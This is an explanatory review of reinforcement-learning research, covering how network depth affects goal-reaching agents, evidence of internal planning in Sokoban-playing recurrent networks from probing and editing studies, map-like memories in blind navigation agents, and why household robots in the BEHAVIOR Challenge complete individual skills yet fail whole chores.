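The algorithm is contrastive reinforcement learning, the CRL of Park and colleagues' comparison. It needs no demonstrations and no hand-designed reward:

1. The agent tries to reach a goal, and the software records what happens, whether or not the agent succeeds.
2. The software picks 512 recorded moments, each with a state that came later in the same recording.
3. One network turns each moment (the state and the action taken) into a point in an abstract space. Another network turns each later state into a point in the same space.
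4. Training pulls a moment's point towards the state that really followed it and pushes it away from the other 511.
5. The policy learns to choose actions whose points lie close to the goal's point.

In the fourth step, the networks learn to identify which of several candidate states came after a given moment. If dᵢⱼ is the distance from moment i to candidate state j, the networks give that state a probability of exp(−dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ), and training raises the probability of the state that actually followed. Because the networks learn from what happened, errors don't pass from one estimate to the next as they do in temporal-difference learning.

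### What depth changed

Policies of this kind usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues tested 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers on ten simulated tasks, and up to 1,024 in one of the mazes. In their networks, shortcuts carry each four-layer block's input past the block, which keeps training stable. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Increase | Ratio |
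|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 | 181 | 5.7 |
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 454 | 2.5 |
| Arm Push Hard | 171 | 410 | 239 | 2.4 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 275 | 25 |
| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 | 60 | 63 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 380 | 7.3 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 172 | 1.8 |
| Humanoid (open ground) | 12.6 | 649 | 636 | 52 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 156 | 50 |
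| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 59 | 1,051 |

The ratios make the gains look more surprising than they are. The largest ratio comes from the smallest increase, because the shallow agent's score was close to zero.

Wang and colleagues call the depth at which a score rises sharply the critical depth. It was 8 layers in Ant Big Maze and 64 in Humanoid U-Maze, where the score jumped again at greater depths. In *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, an account of the study for Princeton's AI Lab, d'Oleire Uquillas writes that extra layers made little difference below the critical depth. Depth mattered more than the number of parameters. Doubling the depth from 4 layers to 8 helped more than making each of the 4 layers eight times as wide, although the wide network had about 35 million parameters and even a narrow network of 32 layers had only about 2 million.

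The agents' behaviour also changes as their networks get deeper. With four layers, the humanoid falls or throws itself at the goal, and with 16 it walks there upright. In Humanoid U-Maze, a wall separates the start from the goal. An agent with 64 layers struggles to get round it and collapses. At 256 layers, some agents fold forward and launch themselves over the wall, while others sit on top of it and wriggle across.

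### How sudden are the jumps?

The score gives partial credit for time but none for distance. A humanoid that walks nine tenths of the way to its goal and falls gets the same zero as one that falls immediately. Wang and colleagues don't report how close the agents came to their goals, which would be the obvious way to check whether the metric produced the jump.

Steady improvement in balance could raise this score many times over. Suppose the goal is 200 steps away and a fall ends the attempt. A humanoid with a 2% chance of falling at each step would spend about one step at the goal on average. If that chance dropped to 0.25%, the average would rise to about 210 steps.

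A later study on the same tasks shows that the choice of score can hide a large improvement. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict how long they would take to reach a goal. In the plain version of the method, which gives no credit for staying at the goal, the humanoid's success rate rose from below 40% with 4 layers to 100% with 32. But its time near the goal stayed negligible at every depth, because it lunged at the target and fell over on arrival.

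Random variation is another problem. The main results average five training runs that differ only in their random seed, and most other experiments used three. If the published margins of error are standard errors over five runs, individual runs in Humanoid Big Maze typically differed from the average of 59 by about 47. Some runs may have learned the task reasonably well while others learned almost nothing. In that case, depth raises the chance that a run learns the task, and the average could rise smoothly even if each run either succeeds or fails.

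The study also tested no depths between 32 and 64 layers, although layers come in blocks of four and seven depths were possible in that range. An apparent jump at a critical depth of 64 could therefore be a steep but continuous rise that starts at 36. In one comparison, four-layer agents never reached a score of 400, while 16-layer agents did, and 32-layer agents reached it with about 15% less training than the 16-layer agents. Beyond 16 layers, extra depth seems simply to speed up learning.

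The increase in score from 12.6 to 649 is still large, and the difference between falling and walking is visible. But the published evidence is not enough to tell whether the ability appears suddenly at a certain network size or improves steeply over a range of sizes.

### Better movement or planning?

Walking upright is a low-level skill, so the change between 4 and 16 layers on open ground is little evidence about planning. The vault over the wall is more interesting because it could be a sensible plan. D'Oleire Uquillas describes it as a faster way to reach the goal than walking around. But the agent might instead always head straight for its goal and have become athletic enough to clear whatever is in the way.

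The second explanation has some support. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, examined 16-layer networks in an ant maze at positions where the goal was near in a straight line but far by the actual route. The standard networks tended to rate a move towards the wall as progress. In the hard humanoid mazes, standard agents also tried to take shortcuts over walls. A higher wall would be a fairer test of planning, since an agent that plans would walk around it instead of trying to vault it.

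Wang and colleagues found better evidence for longer-range ability by testing stitching, which means combining short stretches of experience into a longer route. They trained ants in a U-shaped maze with goals at most 3 units from the start, then tested them on goals up to 6 units away. Agents with 4 layers reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units away. Those with 16 layers did moderately well, and those with 64 sometimes reached the farthest goal.

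This is horizon generalization, and deeper networks did it better without an outside planner. But the test covered only one doubling of distance in one maze, and three depths are too few to reveal a threshold. The limit of 3 units also applied only to the goals the agents received, so they may still have trained on longer routes. An ant could have wandered past its goal, and contrastive learning trains on any later state in a recording.

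Another experiment separated exploration from learning. One agent explored while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned only from its recordings. The deep learner did better than the shallow one when the explorer was deep, but even the deep learner did poorly when the explorer was shallow.

That suggests how sudden gains could arise without any new way of thinking. An agent that balances slightly better gets slightly further, records places it had never reached, and learns from them how to go further still. A small difference in depth could decide whether this loop starts. Consistent with this, depth mostly stopped helping when the recordings were fixed in advance. In two of three such environments, performance fell drastically as depth increased from 4 to 64 layers. If extra layers mainly supplied planning ability, they should help with fixed recordings too, although very deep networks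 may fail there for other reasons, such as memorising the data.

### Shallower networks that do as well

The tasks themselves don't seem to require a particular depth of computation, since other methods generally don't need networks that deep. Even in the original study, the 64-layer agents never surpassed the final score in either humanoid maze of SAC, a standard reinforcement learning method that used a network of ordinary size.

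Klein and colleagues changed only how the networks measure distance, replacing flat space with hyperbolic space, where the room grows exponentially with distance, as the number of twigs does on a branching tree. Two twigs can almost touch even though the route between them runs all the way down to the trunk, just as two points on either side of a maze wall can be close together but far apart by any open path. With this change, 64-layer agents beat the published result for 1,024 layers in Humanoid U-Maze, using about a thirteenth of the parameters and training more than 12 times faster. In their own tests of depth, adding layers beyond 16 brought little further gain. They suspect that deep standard networks use part of their capacity for "unrolling" the maze, which hyperbolic space makes unnecessary.

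In *Three Steps at a Time*, which shares two authors with the original study, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) gave the network three consecutive actions to match with an outcome instead of one. With three actions, a two-layer network did about as well in Ant Hardest Maze as a 16-layer network given single actions. Three actions provide more information about where the agent is heading, so the network has less to infer. *ANCRe* (2026), which proposes rearranging the shortcuts between layers, tested networks of 16 and 64 layers with contrastive learning and concluded that standard networks tend to make poor use of extra depth.

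The survival method also shifts the thresholds. On Arm Push Easy, it came close to the best possible score with 4 layers, while contrastive learning needed 16 for a comparable result. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues also saw a jump between 4 and 8 layers on Arm Binpick Hard, so abrupt-looking gains from depth aren't limited to one algorithm. The depth at which they occur depends on the task, the method and the amount of training.

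Depth also doesn't guarantee success over long horizons. When Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues made an ant maze four times as wide and long, the deep contrastive agent succeeded less than 30% of the time, even with a billion steps of experience. Their method, with 32 layers, stayed above 80%. The goal area didn't grow with the maze, so the task also demanded more precision.

### An earlier case: hide-and-seek

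Researchers had seen apparently sudden abilities in simulated bodies before, without changing the size of the network. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) had teams of agents play hide-and-seek and counted six phases of strategy. At first the seekers chased the hiders. The hiders then learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to a shelter, and the hiders began locking the boxes too.

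These phases appeared as training went on, and the reason for their order is fairly clear. A ramp is useless until there is a shelter to climb into, so practicing with ramps brings no reward until the other team learns to build shelters, and then the reward rises suddenly. The learning algorithm can take the same small steps throughout, because the abrupt change is in the problem the agents face.

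Losing thousands of games because of unlocked ramps could teach agents to lock a ramp before anyone needs it, so this apparent foresight may not involve any look-ahead. The hide-and-seek results show that competition can push agents into longer chains of useful actions, but not how the agents choose those actions.

### Jumps in score, behaviour and mechanism

A jump in score is a sharp rise between one network size or amount of training and the next. A jump in behaviour means the agent starts doing a different kind of thing, such as walking instead of falling. A jump in mechanism means the network computes its actions in a new way, for example by comparing possible routes before it moves. One kind of jump can happen without the others. In Humanoid U-Maze, the score rose sharply at 64 layers, but agents of that depth still collapsed at the wall, and the striking new behaviours appeared at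 256 layers.

Behaviour can also change suddenly while the long-run trend looks smooth. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with dungeons, and made the networks wider rather than deeper. Average reward rose unevenly with computing power, so the team also rated the agents like chess players, by how often each one outscored the others on the same set of games. That rating rose by about 224 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. A line fitted to small runs overestimated the rating of a run with 100 times more computing power by only 81 points, out of about 2,200.

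At the low end of the scale, though, agents trained with 10¹⁴ calculations fought enemies and almost never entered the dungeon. With three times as many calculations, they had learned to enter it and had stopped fighting, even though fighting still earned rewards. For a while the smaller network did better than the larger one, probably because replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity and the smaller network could be trained on more of the game with the same amount of computation. This switch happened below the range to which the team fitted the line, so it isn't known whether the rating would have stayed smooth during the switch.

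The stronger form of the discontinuous account is about how the networks work internally, which neither scores nor videos can settle. The closest evidence in the depth studies is the distances the networks learn. In Ant U4-Maze, shallow standard networks represent a goal behind a wall as close, while deep ones represent its distance along the route around the wall. As in the work on horizon generalization, learning accurate distances can help a policy reach faraway goals without searching through possible futures. Other researchers have found signs of internal look-ahead in game-playing agents, but the depth studies didn't test for it.

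The network's map of the maze could have improved gradually even though its score jumped. Klein and colleagues have a test that can check this directly, which uses pairs of goals that are equally far away in a straight line but differ by at least 10 units in route length. A network that ignores walls picks the longer route about half the time. Running this test at every depth from 4 to 64, in steps of four, would show whether the map improves suddenly at the same depth as the score.

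## Do agents trained only to act learn to plan internally?

The best evidence of internal look-ahead comes from the networks of agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there.

Guez and colleagues trained agents on 900,000 Sokoban levels by reinforcement learning alone. The agents had no search program, no model of the game's rules and no human solutions to copy. They earned ten points for finishing a level and one for each box they pushed onto a target, lost a point for pushing a box off one, and received a small penalty for every move.

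Their best network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It keeps its memory in grids laid out like the board, so every square has its own set of numbers, and information passes mainly between neighbouring squares. In the standard version, three layers run three times before each move, and the memory carries over to the next move. After a billion moves of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen, compared with 84% and 56% for two networks designed around planning procedures.

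An agent can therefore do very well at Sokoban without a built-in planner. Explicit search still helped on the hardest levels, where a larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes and a search program guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours. But good play doesn't prove that the DRC plans, because it might have learned many rules of thumb instead.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that it would store its plan by representing, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

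They tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read the answers from the network's activity. If g is the list of 32 numbers that a layer stores for one square, the probe gives each answer k the score

wₖ · g,

which means that it multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The answer with the highest score wins. A probe with five answers has only 160 weights, so it is very unlikely to be solving the level itself.

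The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed pushes and equals 1 for perfect predictions. The probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four push directions when given one square of the middle layer. A probe given a three-by-three patch of the board itself scored only about 0.4. The network's memory therefore contains information about future pushes that a simple classifier can't get from the nearby squares of the board.

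The decoded answers usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. However, the plan is not a list of moves. When Bush and colleagues tried to decode each of the agent's next ten actions, their probes did only slightly better than probes given only the board.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a similar probe on another DRC and correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

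### Watching the plan change

If the arrows are a plan the network works out, they should improve when it has more time to compute. Researchers can test this by making the agent stand still for the first few steps of a level while the network keeps running. Guez and colleagues found that this extra computing time raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. Bush and colleagues found that the arrows also became more accurate during the pause.

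In the most revealing test, one box sits beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target earns a point immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without any extra time, but it needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors.

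The arrows show why. At first they route the nearer box onto its target. During the pause, a path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reaches the entrance, the arrows for the nearer box change so that the agent pushes it out of the way. So a consequence many moves away changes the first push. The kitchen robot would need to do the same to open the microwave before filling both hands.

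The agent can also change its plan when the level changes. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a way around it. It was less reliable at switching to a shorter route when a wall disappeared. In five published examples, it switched in three and kept to the longer route in two.

Taufeeque and colleagues' agent apparently learned to stall while its plan improved. It sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. It did this mostly in the first five steps of a level, and its decoded plans were worse than usual when it started circling. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. When the team trained new agents with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, these agents replaced much of the circling with waiting.

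### Editing the plan

A plan that researchers can read might still have no influence on what the agent does. To find out, Bush and colleagues used the probe's weights to write to the network's memory as well as read from it. Adding wₖ to the stored numbers,

g′ = g + wₖ,

makes the network represent answer k more strongly on that square.

The researchers built 400 levels with a short and a long route. In 200 of them the routes were for walking to the boxes, and in the other 200 they were for pushing a box to a target. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers edited the agent's activations to mark the squares of the short route as "never" and to put an arrow at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so after edits of similar strength in random directions.

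| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | With random edits | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits can also help the agent. Without extra thinking time, it solved none of 200 levels with the corridor trap. Writing the right arrows at the corridor entrance let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

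Because these levels were handmade for the purpose, Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise edit on difficult standard levels. They changed a box's direction as intended 49.3% of the time. The success rate was 82.5% when they required only that an edit produce at least one of the three alternative directions without an obvious dead end. The agent often resisted pushes that would have trapped a box. When the editing stopped, it usually worked out a better plan and followed it, which an agent replaying a fixed routine would not do.

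### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the procedure in the network's weights. The DRC has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, and 59 of them hold parts of routes. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right when its turn comes. The network builds routes as follows:

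1. It marks a few squares around the boxes, the agent and the targets with initial arrows.
2. It extends these arrows across the board, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers to continue straight and turns mainly when it can't.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes conflict on a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

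To test whether the route channels matter, the team erased the information these channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen route channels cut the success rate by 41.3%, while erasing it from the 37 non-route channels cut the rate by only 10.5%.

Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to search, even within the same group. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans, predict the value of each and choose the best. The group couldn't find where the network stored such values, and the levels that needed more thinking time weren't the ones that took a standard search program more work. The 2025 study found that routes compete and argued that a route's strength acts somewhat like a value. However, this strength doesn't depend on the route's length. The agent tends to take shorter routes because they connect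 a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

The network generates routes, drops those that run into obstacles, and acts on the rest. This process meets the definition of planning that Bush and colleagues use, although it is cruder than comparing complete solutions.

Knowing the mechanism also let the group lengthen the agent's planning horizon. In 2024 they adapted the DRC to boards larger than the ten-by-ten ones used in training. On simple but long zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares and failed beyond that, however much thinking time it had. In 2025 they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. Before this change, longer routes had been too unstable to persist. The agent could make the same moves as before, so the improvement came entirely from how it built plans.

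### When planning appears in training

Researchers examined the training of two agents, and planning appeared early in both. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million moves and saved a copy after every million moves for the first 50 million. The arrows largely emerged during those first 50 million moves and improved slightly afterwards. Copies with more accurate arrows also gained more from thinking time.

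In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million moves, less than 4% of training. Success on the medium levels kept rising for much longer.

| Moves of training | Standard levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

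The agent's planning emerged early in training, but it seems to have developed gradually, because across many copies of the agent, more accurate arrows went with a greater benefit from extra thinking time. But Bush and colleagues say that the agent benefits reliably from extra time only once its arrows are sufficiently developed. Steady improvement in the plan representation could therefore still produce a fairly abrupt change in behaviour, just as steadily improving skills can make success on a long chore rise sharply.

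The benefit from thinking time is also an imperfect measure of planning. On medium levels, the benefit slowly declined late in training even as the agent solved more of those levels. The researchers suspect that the agent had become better at judging when to stall, so it gained less from a forced pause.

### A puzzle with no motor problem

The Sokoban agent has no motor control to learn, because choosing "up" moves it up one square unless something is in the way. Since its motor skill never changes, researchers can't measure how its planning varies with that skill, so this agent can't be used to test the incremental account.

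The results do count against a strict version of the separate-source account. These agents learned to plan from the consequences of their own actions, without language pretraining, human examples or built-in search. Planning can therefore come from learning to act, but this doesn't show that it can come from learning to control a body.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. Mistakes were often permanent, so foresight was valuable, and the levels were too varied to memorise. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse than networks trained on many more, solving a smaller share even of their own training levels. They suspect that a larger set contains enough easy levels to prepare an agent for the hard ones.

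The network's board-shaped grid also suited the game. A network with memory but no such grid solved only 74% of levels, and the version tested with extra thinking time didn't improve. But planning may not require both a grid and memory. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a network that has no memory but keeps the board's layout and refines its routes from one layer to the next.

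They also examined a DRC agent in a small version of Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player. They found little sign that the agent planned a route for the whole game, but they could decode which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps. This may be a sensible adaptation, since a long plan is less useful when the ghosts keep moving. The result also suggests that the 50-step plans found in Sokoban depend partly on nothing moving unless the agent moves it.

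### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated cylindrical agent to navigate scans of real houses. It could go forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop. It had no camera or touch sensor, only a reading of its own position and heading. Given a destination such as "5 metres north, 2 metres west", it succeeded in 95.1% of attempts in houses it had never entered.

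Blind agents without memory almost always failed to reach their destinations. With memory, performance improved as the agents could draw on more past steps, up to about 1,000. To find out what an agent remembered, the researchers copied its memory at the end of a trip into a second blind agent, which then made the same trip. The second agent left out detours and took shortcuts across floor that the first had never crossed. It scored 85% on a scale where 100% means reaching every destination by the shortest route, 13 points more than an identical agent that started with an empty memory.

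The researchers could also decode a rough floor plan from the agent's memory. This is good evidence that the agent learned a map, but it doesn't show that the agent uses the map to plan. A decoder could predict where the agent would be ten steps later, at most 2.5 metres away, but did no better than chance over longer ranges. The failure at longer ranges is weak evidence against planning, because the agent can't plan around walls it hasn't bumped into yet. It wouldn't take a path it knew led to a dead end, so there is no reason to expect its memory to predict its later backtracking.

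Giving the agent a depth camera didn't make its map clearer. The floor plan decoded from the trained agent's memory scored better than one decoded from an untrained network's memory on one measure and worse on another. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see has less need to remember. Like Sokoban, the task also poses no real motor problem, since every move is exact unless the agent hits something.

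### Looking for plans in robot policies

Robot policies are harder to examine. Their networks are usually far larger than the DRC, which has about 1.3 million parameters, and environments such as kitchens don't divide neatly into squares. Researchers have begun to probe and edit these networks, but mostly to answer questions other than whether the policies plan internally.

*AdaPolicy* (2026), which trains robot policies to anticipate their next chunk of actions, comes closest to testing look-ahead. It tests whether probes can predict where an object will be up to 48 control steps later while a simulated robot stacks two blocks. The test leaves out periods when the object is still, so a probe can't succeed by repeating the current position. But at the BEHAVIOR benchmark's 30 commands per second, 48 steps would take only 1.6 seconds. An accurate prediction over that time may reflect a movement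 already under way, and doesn't require a plan that spans several skills.

Planning also involves judging possible futures. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) looks for this ability in policies that learned only to copy actions. It trains a probe to estimate from a policy's internal activity whether an attempt will succeed, then uses the estimate to choose among action sequences the policy proposes. The policy's activity thus contains information about likely success. However, the researchers added the selection program, so this doesn't show that the policy uses the information when it acts by itself.

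*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that finding information with a probe doesn't show that it affects behaviour, which takes an intervention to establish. *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (2026) intervenes by shifting a policy's internal state towards the states it has when processing expert demonstrations, in order to make the robot more robust. Such an edit could work equally well on a policy that has no plan.

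Failing to find a plan inside an agent would not prove much either. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLAs in which averaging activity across tokens destroyed information the models needed to act. The probes in *AdaPolicy* average similarly, so they could miss a plan that is there. Researchers knew where to look in the Sokoban network because each square of the board had its own place in the network's memory.

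None of these studies demonstrates look-ahead in a robot policy as rigorously as the Sokoban research, in which researchers decoded an agent's plan, watched it change, and edited it to alter what happened many moves later. There is also less reason to expect look-ahead in robot policies, because most of them learn by copying people who have already done the planning, whereas Sokoban agents lost reward when they failed to look ahead.

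## Why do household robots with working skills still fail whole chores?

Researchers can't yet read a plan inside a robot policy as they can in a Sokoban agent, so they mostly judge these policies by the tasks they complete. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest based on Stanford's benchmark, tests them on whole chores. The robot has a mobile base, a bending torso and two arms, with one camera on its head and one on each wrist. According to Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge*, the organisers supplied 20,000 human demonstrations for the 2026 contest, totalling 1,950 hours.

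A robot's Q-score on a chore is the fraction of the chore's goal conditions it meets, so a robot that meets them all scores 1. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* calls the Q-score a smoother and more reliable way to compare policies than full-task success, which gives no partial credit.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chores | 50 | 100 |
| Houses | 3 | 7 |
| Average human time per chore | 6 min 37 s | 5 min 52 s |
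| Time limit | 2 × human time | 1.5 × human time |
| Winner's Q-score | 0.260 | 0.683 |
| Winner's full-task success | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Runner-up's Q-score | 0.251 | 0.615 |
| Runner-up's full-task success | 11.4% | 41.2% |

All the scores in the table come from private tests. The chores and time limits changed between the two years, so the columns aren't directly comparable. But He and colleagues, the 2026 runners-up, also tested their system on the 50 older chores, using the public test cases. Their system averaged 0.588 and completed 38.1% of attempts, while the 2025 winner averaged 0.261 and completed 11.2% with more time. Easier chores therefore don't explain the improvement.

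The 2026 winner was The North Star, a team from Huawei's Noah lab. A Huawei team of the same name came fourth in 2025 with a Q-score of 0.120. *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase (网易), describes the new system, HiPhys-RSI. Its coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, study a chore's instructions and demonstrations, write a program to control the robot, and revise the program after examining logs and video of the result. People can also correct the agents' work at this stage. During a test, the system runs either a finished program or a VLA, depending on the chore.

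The winning score therefore partly measures how well language models can program a robot. He and colleagues used no coding agents, so their result is better evidence of what a trained policy can do.

### Testing one skill at a time

When a robot fails early in a chore, it never gets to try the later skills. To test those too, Ma and colleagues built Behavior-Skill, a benchmark that replays a human demonstration until just before a skill begins, saves the simulator's state, and lets a policy take over. For example, a policy might start with the popcorn already in the microwave and only have to close the door. The policy gets twice as long as the person took, and the simulator checks a condition written for that skill.

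The team tested two VLAs on every skill in 500 demonstrations, ten for each of the 50 chores from 2025. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed 48.4% of the skills, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 completed 42.5%. Both were fairly reliable at moving to a place, sweeping a surface and letting go of an object. They were much worse at picking things up, closing doors, opening and closing lids, and pouring, which mostly depend on precise contact with an object. The models' similar results suggest that the difficulty isn't specific to one of them.

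In these tests, the policies received an instruction for each skill. Ma and colleagues also trained versions that received only an instruction for the whole chore and had to infer the next step from their observations. Those versions completed 42.4% and 36.9% of the skills, about six percentage points less than with skill instructions. The gap was larger for some chores. In a separate test of π0.5 on 12 chores, skill instructions raised the completion rate from 50.4% to 70.4% for the popcorn chore but slightly lowered it for hanging pictures.

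Six points is only a rough estimate of the value of knowing the next step, because the two versions were also trained with different instructions. The policies still failed more than half of the skills when a person had completed every earlier step and the instruction specified what to do next. A bad plan can't explain those failures, although some may come from misunderstanding the instruction.

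### Working skills, no points

A policy can perform most of a chore's skills in isolation and still score zero on the whole chore. Ma and colleagues tested one version of π0.5 on three chores, both on the individual skills and on the whole chore. For washing a baseball cap, 80% of the skills worked in isolation, but the Q-score for the whole chore was 0. The figures were 69% and 0 for cooking hot dogs, and 75% and 0.10 for popcorn. In the popcorn example they analysed, the robot reached only five of the eight skills.

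The scoring explains part of this gap, because the Q-score counts the goal conditions a robot meets, not the steps it completes. Both goal conditions for the popcorn task require cooked popcorn, so a robot that opens the microwave, puts the bag in and closes the door but never presses the button scores zero.

In other chores, a robot can score well without finishing. When the system built by He and colleagues sorted vegetables, it met 71% of the goal conditions on average but completed only one attempt in 30. Misplacing one vegetable doesn't affect the credit for the others. A low Q-score can therefore result from one failed early step, while a high one can come from many easy steps that don't depend on each other.

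### One chore in 25 million

The 10,000 demonstrations in Behavior-Skill contain 235,492 skills, or about 23.5 each. If a robot completed each skill with a probability of 48.4% and had to stop at its first failure, the pⁿ model would predict a success rate of

0.484^23.5 ≈ 0.00000004,

or about one chore in 25 million. In reality, the 2025 winner completed about one in eight. Under the same model, that would take a success rate of 91.5% per skill, and the 38.1% that He and colleagues achieved on the same chores would take 96%.

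One reason for the difference is that Ma and colleagues tested fairly standard versions of the two VLAs, while the contest teams spent months adapting theirs.

The average success rate also hides large differences between chores. The system from He and colleagues picked up the trash and stored the honey in all 30 attempts, but never made a pizza or cleaned a trumpet. If a robot always completed six of the 50 chores and never completed the other 44, its success rate would be 12%, close to the 2025 winner's. Applying pⁿ to the average success rate of all the skills would predict almost no successes, just as averaging over easy and hard kitchens predicts too few.

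A robot can complete a chore without completing every skill that a demonstrator used. For example, Larchenko's policy put the trash bin down too early and then skipped the step of picking it up. A skill test counts the missing step as a failure even if the chore succeeds.

### Second attempts

A robot also has more chances to correct a mistake during a whole chore. Behavior-Skill stops a skill after twice the time a person took, but the contest limits only the total time, so a robot that does the easy steps quickly can spend several minutes on a difficult grasp. At its fastest setting, He and colleagues' system averaged 211 seconds in successful attempts at 60 chores, compared with 313 seconds for people. The time limit was 1.5 times the human average, which left the system more than four minutes to spare.

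Hand-written rules trigger some of the second attempts. Larchenko and colleagues treat a gripper that has closed completely as having missed its object, so their software opens it again. The rule doesn't apply at steps where demonstrators often closed the gripper on purpose, such as pressing a button.

Policies trained on many chores also learn to recover from mistakes, even though the demonstrations contain almost no recoveries. Larchenko and colleagues found that policies trained on a single chore didn't try to recover. Their 2025 policy, trained on many chores, made tentative attempts, and their 2026 policy, trained on 100 chores, tried more often and with less hesitation. For example, it picked up a beetroot it had dropped and continued the chore.

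This is some of the better evidence for the incremental account, since broader control experience seems to have helped the robot get through long chores without a separate recovery mechanism. But the 2026 policy also trained for longer and had other improvements, so the number of chores may not be the main cause.

Trying again helps only if the robot does something different. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* tested this with a real robot that made pour-over coffee. After the robot failed at one of two steps with the filter, the same policy tried again and succeeded in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Adding a small network that uses recent actions and observations to adjust the next attempt raised success to 94 and 82 out of 100. The basic policy could make most of the necessary movements but tended to repeat its mistake. The added network helped it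 learn from the previous attempt, which requires memory but not foresight about the rest of the task.

### When a finished skill leaves the robot in the wrong place

A skill can also succeed in a way that makes the next one fail, as happened with Spot. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on BEHAVIOR. They trained versions of π0.5 for different groups of skills and tested them in two ways.

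In one test, each skill began from a saved moment in a human demonstration, as in Behavior-Skill. The policies succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts (87%), including all seven at opening a door and 28 of 29 at picking something up. These rates are much higher than those in Behavior-Skill, probably in part because each policy specialised in a few skills. The scoring also differed. A vision-language model scored the attempts from camera images and people checked its decisions, whereas Behavior-Skill uses conditions in the simulator.

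In the other test, the same policies had to do ten complete chores, with three attempts at each. A software agent selected one skill at a time and used a vision-language model to check the result every 200 control steps. After each check, the agent could move on, let the robot continue, or change the next step. Almost no attempt achieved the chore's goal, and on average the robot completed 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan.

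The robot did much worse than its success rate on individual skills would predict, even though it could try again after a failure. If every skill had succeeded 87% of the time regardless of what came before, and the first failure had ended the attempt, the robot would have completed about 45% of the steps on average and finished about six of the 30 chores. A single reviewer scored the videos somewhat strictly, giving no credit for valid alternatives to the reference plan, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

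Rui and colleagues attribute these failures to where each skill leaves the robot. The robot may stop where it can see a can clearly but not reach it, or open a door and lose sight of the next object.

A stricter check after each movement then let the agent move on only when the target appeared to be within arm's reach. This revealed 12 more cases in which the robot wasn't ready for the next skill and led to 25 more attempts to get into position. The robot could now finish the radio chore, but the most common problem was still that a skill began from an awkward position and ran out of time. Human reviewers agreed that 20 of 21 sampled failures were real, but they didn't check the causes the software had assigned.

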